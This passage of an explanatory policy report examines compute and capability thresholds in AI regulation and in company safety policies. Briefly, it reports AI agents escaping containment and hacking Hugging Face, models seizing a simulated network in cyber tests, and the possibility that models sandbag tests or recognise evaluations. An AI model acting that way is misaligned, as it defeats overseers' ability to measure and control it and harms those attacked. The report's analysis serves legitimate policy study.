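operations, where the active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for each token. A model with 100 billion of them and 15 trillion tokens of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU line. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and be just over.

Compute is also expensive, so a compute threshold exempts most small developers without referring to their size. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40 percent of its peak speed. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 25,000 of these chips for almost four months and cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. A run of 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

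A developer can't easily disguise a training run of this size from an auditor with access to its records, because the chips, electricity and cloud bills leave traces. The model can't change how much computation was used to train it either, although it could deliberately underperform on a capability test. Outsiders without those records have to estimate the computation, and the Claude disclosure showed that their estimates can be far off.

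SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to weigh similar considerations when it recommends changes to the definitions each year: whether developers can tell early if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

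Compute has these advantages even if it doesn't track risk closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using it only as a first filter to select models for evaluation, with the results then informing the choice of safeguards. Most of the AI experts in the survey described earlier also rejected compute as the sole measure of unacceptable risk. A filter can still be useful if many harmless models fall above the threshold, because testing them costs comparatively little. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem because nobody examines them.

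### The Claude disclosure

In his reply to OpenAI on 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

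Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, warned the same day that a legal threshold based only on 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his statement. Like Kaplan, he would also consider models' capabilities and how much AI speeds up research. He acknowledged that Anthropic would lose some competitive advantage by publishing the information but thought the issue was important enough to justify it.

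The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, so it counts compute in roughly the same way as SB 53. But "most" allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in that discussion, thinks the largest Claude models, such as Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic has not said which models were below the line or given a figure for each one, and its statement doesn't cover other companies.

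### How a fixed line drifts

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, such as better data and more efficient model designs. Ho and colleagues estimated that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given ability takes *C* operations today, then after *t* years it takes

*C* / 6^*t*

At a sixfold gain per year, a tenfold gain in efficiency takes ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations at the start of that period needs 10²⁵ at the end.

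Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, just over 14 months before the Claude disclosure. The table shows how far the line could have drifted in 14 months at different rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold gain | Operations that now match 10²⁶ when SB 53 became law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 15 months | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 times | 12 months | 0.7 × 10²⁵ |

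At the middle rate, a threshold of 10²⁵ today would cover roughly the same abilities as a threshold of 10²⁶ did when the law passed. Lowering the threshold would therefore restore the original coverage, but after another 15 months the new threshold would be as outdated as the old one is now.

The calculation is less reliable for smaller models, because some improvements only help much in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If most gains are like this, a rate measured at the frontier overstates how quickly a small developer can catch up. The EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, matching a model trained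 at that threshold would take less than 5 × 10²² operations three years later. This is below the 10²³ that the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with so little compute could hardly have all the abilities of a leading model from 2023, so the calculation probably fails well before that point.

The EU Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold by delegated act, which is faster than passing a new law, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change to the legislature.

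### What SB 53 still covers

A Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model under SB 53, so Anthropic doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. But if Anthropic has trained or begun training even one frontier model, it is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It would then have to publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, even if every other Claude model were below the threshold. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

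But the company-level duties don't fill the whole gap, because many of them concern catastrophic risks from frontier models. A developer could have an excellent framework that never mentions its most capable model, if that model took little compute to train. And a company with $50 billion in revenue would have no duties under the law if all its models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, a case the disclosure makes easier to imagine.

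An important incident had already fallen outside SB 53. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. McCandlish blames the law's reliance on compute, but lowering the compute threshold might not have brought the hack under the law. SB 53's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that materially increases catastrophic risk by deceiving its developer. A hack that harmed only data could fall outside that definition whatever the size of the model.

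Gaps like these matter even though SB 53 imposes few limits on developers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), the law's main purpose is to generate evidence for later laws. If the most efficient developers release their strongest models without the required reports, the state loses evidence about the methods that make its threshold obsolete.

California law may soon depend less on compute. In November 2026, state officials recommended that California set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and be able to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* instead praises SB 53 for focusing on the largest developers, but argues that the law's value depends on keeping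 the definition of "frontier" up to date.

### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵

Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently, which would leave more of its models between the two thresholds. This makes it harder to dismiss the proposal as an attempt to burden rivals. However, Anthropic can't see its rivals' training data, and it can afford compliance more easily than a small company can.

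A confidential draft of Anthropic's proposed federal law leaked in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The government would thus use the compute line to select models for examination and a separate risk threshold to determine which ones it could block.

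David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in a post that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", but accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that small firms would find the costs harder to absorb than large firms would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed threshold at about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations it associates with leading models.

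Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison. If some models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ operations, their compute was less than ten times a threshold of 10²⁵. But Sacks's worry about start-ups doesn't depend on that ratio. If the price of computation fell by 30 percent a year, a $14 million training run would cost about $7 million in two years, and many ordinary software companies could exceed the threshold.

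A size test can answer much of this objection. The table applies three possible rules to five invented companies.

| Company | Revenue | Largest model | 10²⁶ only | 10²⁵ only | 10²⁵ and $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a customer-service model | $20 million | 2 × 10²⁵ | No | Covered | No |
| Leading lab with an efficient frontier model | $10 billion | 6 × 10²⁵ | No | Covered | Covered |
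| Small lab with a model skilled at hacking | $50 million | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Covered | No |
| Retailer with a model for product searches | $200 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | No | Covered | Covered |
| New lab that has investors but no sales | $0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered | No |

Adding a revenue threshold to the compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations exempts the harmless start-up and still covers the leading lab. But it also exempts the small lab with the dangerous model and the new lab with the largest model, and it still covers the retailer. SB 53 avoids part of this problem by giving lighter duties to frontier developers with little revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed spending trigger would cover the new lab, since a company can't train a model of that size without spending a lot.

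Revenue thresholds also take effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that grew from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. At the current pace of AI development, it might release several generations of models before then.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the wording of the size test. If the law clearly exempts small companies, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cost start-ups little, and the case for it is strong because the existing threshold misses models that everyone would call frontier. Sacks's objection is serious if there is no clear exemption. An exemption is safe only as long as small companies can't build the most dangerous models, and efficiency gains make that less likely to hold every year.

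### A definition that moves with the frontier

McCandlish thinks the compute threshold should be lower because it misses efficient models. Other researchers worry that a fixed threshold will cover far too many models as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

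Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it addresses. A threshold aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, should fall as models need less compute to gain that ability. A threshold aimed at the unknown abilities of the most advanced models should rise as the largest training runs grow, so that regulators can concentrate on a few models. Kumar and Manning found that a relative threshold, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

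The EU Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a definition that shifts as models improve. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the "most advanced" models. GPT-4o was among the strongest models when OpenAI released it in May 2024, but fifteen months later GPT-5 was about 20 points ahead on the Epoch index. Read literally, the definition would then have excluded GPT-4o, although its capabilities had not changed. The compute presumption never expires, so a provider whose old model exceeded 10²⁵ operations might try to rebut it by pointing to stronger competitors.

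A moving definition makes some sense for risks that depend on novelty. Once attackers can use GPT-5, an older model adds little to the danger, and defenders have had time to prepare for it. But *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) points out that manipulation, discrimination and false information can spread through any widely used model. The paper is concerned with how a failure in one place spreads to others, as in a banking crisis. A modest model built into hospitals and power networks could pose more of this risk than a huge model that few people use.

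Hacker and colleagues prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets its cut-point for the largest online platforms at 45 million monthly users in the EU. This measures reach, which is a better proxy than training compute for discrimination at scale. Reach would be a poor proxy for the danger of a stolen model that helps one group make a weapon, because a few users are enough to cause that harm. The annex to the AI Act lets the Commission consider the number of users when it designates a model, but Hacker and colleagues object that designation remains tied to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

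### How firms behave near a cut-point

Firms can respond to a numerical threshold by staying just below it, and French labour law is a well-studied example. Between 1995 and 2007, a company that reached 50 employees had to set up a works council, share profits with its staff and follow stricter procedures for collective dismissals, among other duties. In a 2016 analysis of French firms in those years, the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found far more firms with just under 50 employees than expected from a smooth distribution, and far fewer with just over 50. They estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

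Some of this bunching existed only in what firms reported. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later compared the staff numbers that firms declared for tax with payroll records, where the bunching below 50 was much smaller. Some firms had apparently reached 50 employees but reported fewer. A regulator who relies on a company's own count therefore has to watch for false reports as well as real changes in behaviour.

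Engineers can design a product around a legal limit, as Nvidia did with its AI chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that reached two cut-points, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia's A100 exceeded the performance limit and transferred 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the other limit. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, which did calculations just as fast but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. It also made the H800, a similar version of the newer H100, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

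The United States closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the transfer limit and scoring chips by total performance and by performance per unit of area. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose performance score of 2,368 was about 1 percent below the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. The limits did reduce what Nvidia could sell, since the H20 was much slower than the H100 at the calculations used in training. But they also led Nvidia to give the chip very fast memory, which the limits didn't measure and which is useful for running a finished model.

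There is no public evidence that an AI developer has deliberately kept a training run below a legal compute threshold. The Claude disclosure isn't evidence of this, since efficiency alone could explain the figures and Anthropic is asking for a lower threshold that would include more of its models. But the lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because companies usually keep their compute secret and outside estimates are too rough to reveal a cluster of models just below a threshold. If estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would appear to exceed a 10²⁶ threshold about 44 percent of the time.

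A developer would lose little by staying below a compute limit. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, cutting a training run by a tenth would set the developer back about three weeks. The developer could also use a larger model to generate training data, since SB 53 does not clearly count the compute used for that. By comparison, a French firm that stops at 49 employees to stay below a legal limit loses the work of everyone it would have hired.

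However, the incentive to avoid SB 53 is weak. Its duties are mostly reports and procedures, and its fines are at most $1 million per violation, while a training run near the line costs more than $100 million. Nvidia, by contrast, redesigned its chips to avoid losing most of a huge market. If legislators attach much heavier duties to a compute line, such as approval before release, more developers will probably aim just below it. Detecting that would require confidential compute figures for models on both sides of the line, and SB 53 requires no reports on models below it.

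## Company capability thresholds in practice

A law that sets its threshold by training computation can miss a dangerous model that took little computation to train. Company policies avoid this by basing thresholds on dangerous abilities, but someone then has to find out whether a model has them. Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all had models near their own thresholds. The evidence for OpenAI's highest rating is now fairly clear, but researchers who saw much of Anthropic's confidential data still could not say for certain whether Anthropic had crossed one of its thresholds.

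### Anthropic's first ladder

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that could act on their own to a limited degree. In the post announcing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had left ASL-4 and above "largely undefined" because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

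Once a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to protect it more strictly against misuse and theft. The company also hoped that outsiders would recognise when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would then use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to require the same protections. This could work only if it was reasonably clear that the model had crossed the threshold.

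A model can pass a threshold between two rounds of tests, so the first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety buffer. The tests had to detect that a model was approaching the dangerous level while it was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) away. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it did not design its tests in one domain to establish this buffer, because its methods could not give confident predictions. It also finished one round of tests three days late and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. The lack of a buffer is the most important lapse, because without one a company can't tell how far below the threshold a model is.

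Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model in two situations. Either the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or they had surpassed a threshold and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. The rule did not mention a model that was close to a threshold and might have passed it.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards, mainly because the model might help people develop chemical or biological weapons. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not determined that the model had passed the capability threshold for those safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for every earlier model. In practice, this meant a model got the stricter safeguards unless evidence showed it was safely below the threshold. This approach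 makes sense if failing to restrict a dangerous model is much worse than restricting a harmless one.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed what ASL-3 security covered. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic calls the revision minor, and few companies could stop a determined insider. But a company that writes both the threshold and the standard can change either as a model nears the threshold, and outsiders who see only the label "ASL-3" won't notice.

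### The zone of ambiguity

After more than two years, Anthropic concluded that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. It called this range the "zone of ambiguity" and gave biology as its example.

If a model fails quick tests of biological knowledge, there is a strong argument that the risk is low, because a model that doesn't know the material can't help anyone much. Anthropic's models now pass most of these tests, so the argument no longer works for them. But passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high, because a would-be attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill, and the model may not make up for a lack of them. Adding more questions would reduce the standard error of the score but wouldn't make the test a more valid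 measure of risk.

A better test measures whether people do better at laboratory work with the model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, and the results were still ambiguous. This can easily happen. In a hypothetical trial, 40 people attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help and 40 attempt it without, and 35 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second succeed. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to 34. The model might have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them. Halving the width of that interval would take about 160 people in each group.

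Laboratory trials are also slow, and Anthropic notes that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. If a trial takes six months and a company releases a model every two months, the result applies to a model that has had three successors. A clearly negative result would no longer be reassuring about the newest model, but a clearly positive one would probably still hold, since later models are unlikely to be less capable.

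The threshold for AI research became ambiguous at about the same time. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, which was then the lower of two thresholds in that domain. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model was judged to have crossed the threshold.

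Precaution is a better response to uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold inside a company than outside it. Anthropic could adopt ASL-3 safeguards while still in doubt because they were affordable. But "we can't rule it out" is a weak argument for asking a government to impose costs on a whole industry, and Anthropic found that its own uncertainty weakened its case for joint action. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". If a model might need such security, precaution would mean halting work on it, so doubt about whether it has crossed the threshold would have far greater consequences.

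### Risk Reports in place of fixed levels

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations still match capabilities to safeguards, but Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if other companies don't. Version 3.0 also moved the notes on the AI Safety Levels to an appendix, where they remain in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

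Anthropic now relies heavily on two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for worrying behaviour. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress towards them. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and its safeguards fit together, and give an overall level of risk. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body partly independent of the company's management, has been able to request a review and has had to approve the reviewers.

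Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change as the end of a pledge to stop training a model at a given threshold unless Anthropic could be certain of safety. The new policy lets the company respond more flexibly. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone involved in the update replied to critics that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones.

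The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he called version 3.0 "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and saw little in it that would bind the company. He thought the most important parts were the regular reports, the roadmap, and the points at which executives, the board or the trust could veto a big advance. His criticism is compatible with the insider's defence. If Anthropic could always withdraw its promise to stop, the earlier versions offered less protection than many people believed, so version 3.0 gave up less than it seemed to.

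METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's first Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but later information, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before automating it completely.

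Anthropic's 186-page August report covered February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model with bad aims might do harm in an important setting. It also corrected its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering that a safeguard classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had had a gap for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic revealed a lot that it did not have to disclose.

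These reports still use ordered labels. "Low" and "very low" need a boundary between them, as ASL-2 and ASL-3 did, and two careful readers could put it in different places. The reports are an improvement because the argument behind the label is at least partly public, so an evaluator such as METR can accept the label and still reject the reasoning.

### A doubling in the pace of progress

One of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy concerns the speed of AI research, and it contains a number. Anthropic meets it if AI helps to double the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sets out the conditions:

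1. Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would see in two years at the baseline pace.
2. The baseline takes account of the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and of the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
3. Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
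4. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

There is also a separate route, which is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Readers of version 3.0 found "doubling" unclear because it could refer to either the pace of progress or researchers' productivity. Version 3.1 specified the pace of progress. The two can differ a great deal. If half the time on a project goes into writing code and half into waiting for experiments to run, AI that makes the writing eight times as fast makes the whole project only 1.8 times as fast. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that some colleagues at METR reject, calculated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output by the second quarter of 2026. In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees put their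 own speed-up at about twelvefold. Neither figure would show that the threshold had been met, because both are estimates of researchers' productivity.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the autumn. The table follows Zinner's comparison of successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed for a planned share sale.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | The acceleration is less than a factor of 2 |
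| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This has already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, but the assessment is uncertain |
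| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The confidential version of the August report was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also described a true factor above 2 as "plausible". METR, which had access to the confidential version, calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

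In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed what they called its "early warning threshold". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, concluded from the evaluators' findings and the text of the policy that it had.

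### Why the evidence could not settle it

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, drew on eleven weeks of access to internal data and about fifteen staff interviews. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

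That range is not a formal confidence interval, but it allows a rough calculation. On a logarithmic scale, 2 is almost exactly halfway between 1.3 and 3. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on that scale, the chance that the true factor is above 2 is 48 percent if the range covers 90 percent of the possibilities, and 49 percent if it covers half of them. The width hardly matters because the best estimate is so close to 2.

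How confidently an evaluator can place a score above or below a threshold depends on its distance from the threshold in standard errors. On the first reading of METR's range, the standard error is about 25 percent. To be 95 percent confident that a measured factor of 1.97 was below 2, an evaluator would need a standard error of less than 1 percent. With a standard error of 25 percent, the estimate would have to be below about 1.3 or above about 3 to give the same confidence. Most of the values that anyone has seriously proposed fall in the ambiguous range between those two figures.

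The benchmark evidence alone, however, slightly favors a factor below 2. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main result of 1.9 from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By the same kind of calculation, the chance of a factor above 2 is about 40 percent. But the interval reflects only the uncertainty in the models' scores. With other reasonable choices in the analysis, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. The result depends heavily on choices that the policy doesn't specify.

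METR's estimate differs from the measure defined in the policy. It covers well-specified tasks, where a computer or a person can grade the result, while the policy covers progress in capabilities more generally. The baselines also differ. If AI tools had already made research 10 percent faster during METR's baseline period, a measured factor of 1.9 would be about 2.1 compared with a period without such help. METR's headline figure also includes acceleration from every cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, which would probably count as a "substantial part", but it called this judgement very uncertain. AP (2026) fairly summarised the study as finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but that finding can't show whether the company had crossed its own threshold.

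More openness would help, but perhaps not enough. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. So outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. But METR's staff and Anthropic's researchers had seen much of the redacted evidence, and many of them were still uncertain.

Anthropic based its determination on expectations, so it didn't have to wait for a clear measurement. There is a good reason to allow this, since benchmark scores for a new model reflect research done months earlier, and a company that waits for a confirmed trend may respond too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which were among the redacted material. The prospectus doesn't identify those models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.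 Anthropic also had mixed incentives. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose a risk early, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for the industry to slow down.

The determination classified Anthropic's rate of progress, not any particular model. That is why the company could say one day that its newest released model had not met the threshold and the next day that the threshold had been met. The determination also didn't trigger a fixed list of controls. Zinner describes company plans for better records of AI development, ambitious security research and more systematic checks of models' aims. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

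### OpenAI's Critical level for hacking

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. Neither definition contains a number, and people could reasonably disagree about what words such as "many" and "well-protected" mean.

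OpenAI had already taken a precaution at a lower level in July 2025, when it applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card, its safety report on the product, that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition of High capability. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

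In August 2026, OpenAI likewise said it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It designated GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and released the model with added safeguards on 3 September. Two days is too short to design and test protections for such a model, so OpenAI presumably did most of that work while it was still unsure about the level. This is consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as at release. The designation probably did more to inform outsiders than to start the safety work.

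OpenAI's levels classify what a model is able to do, so a Critical model isn't necessarily too dangerous to release. The risk from a released product also depends on how well its safeguards prevent people from using that ability, which a capability level doesn't measure. Two models could both be Critical even if an expert could defeat one model's safeguards in an hour while the other's held for months.

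The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later provided strong outside evidence for the rating. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), it reported that both models took over its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research during the runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute believes the results support the Critical rating for both models.

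The test had important limits. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, so the results reflect the models' ability, not the risk from the public product. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real company may notice an intruder and respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than intended. And a single simulated network can't establish what a model could do to "many" real systems. Even with these limits, the models don't look borderline, though it is uncertain how often such attacks would succeed against an alert defender.

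Anthropic's factor of 2 is more precise than OpenAI's definition, but the precision doesn't help much when the best estimate is so close to the threshold. OpenAI's case is easier to decide, despite the vaguer definition, because the model is far beyond the threshold. The raters in Aiken's experiment likewise had little trouble with a missile defence system. But the clear evidence about GPT-6 Astra came almost three months after its release. In August, when OpenAI had to decide how to prepare, it could say only that it could not rule out the level.

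### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version came out in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels", at which an AI system's abilities could bring a heightened risk of severe harm if the company did nothing to reduce it. The levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. One of the research levels is similar to Anthropic's threshold because it concerns AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates.

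The framework uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching each critical level. Each test has an alert threshold, which a model should reach before the critical level. The alert warns the company that the model might reach that level before the next round of tests. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy had a similar purpose.

Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks in 2025 but not the critical level, according to the technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro was still between the two thresholds that November. An alert is therefore weak evidence about when a model will reach the critical level, but this one gave engineers time to prepare without requiring the company to declare a danger it had not found.

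An invented example shows how large such a margin should be. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 60 percent on a test with a standard error of 4 points. Models improve by up to 2 points a month, and the company tests them every three months. The margin must include 6 points for progress between tests and, if the company wants to be 95 percent sure of catching a model that would reach the critical level, about 7 points for chance error. The alert threshold should therefore be about 47 percent.

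| Pace of improvement | Time between tests | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 3 months | 47% |
| 4 points a month | 3 months | 41% |
| 4 points a month | 1 month | 49% |

If the pace of progress doubles, as it may have at Anthropic, a margin that was wide enough no longer is. The company can lower the alert threshold, which flags more models that are far from dangerous, or it can test more often. Testing every month at the faster pace allows a slightly higher threshold than the original. But this works only for tests that are quick to run, since a company can't repeat a six-month laboratory trial every month.

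Even a wide margin may not catch a model that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

### What the thresholds changed

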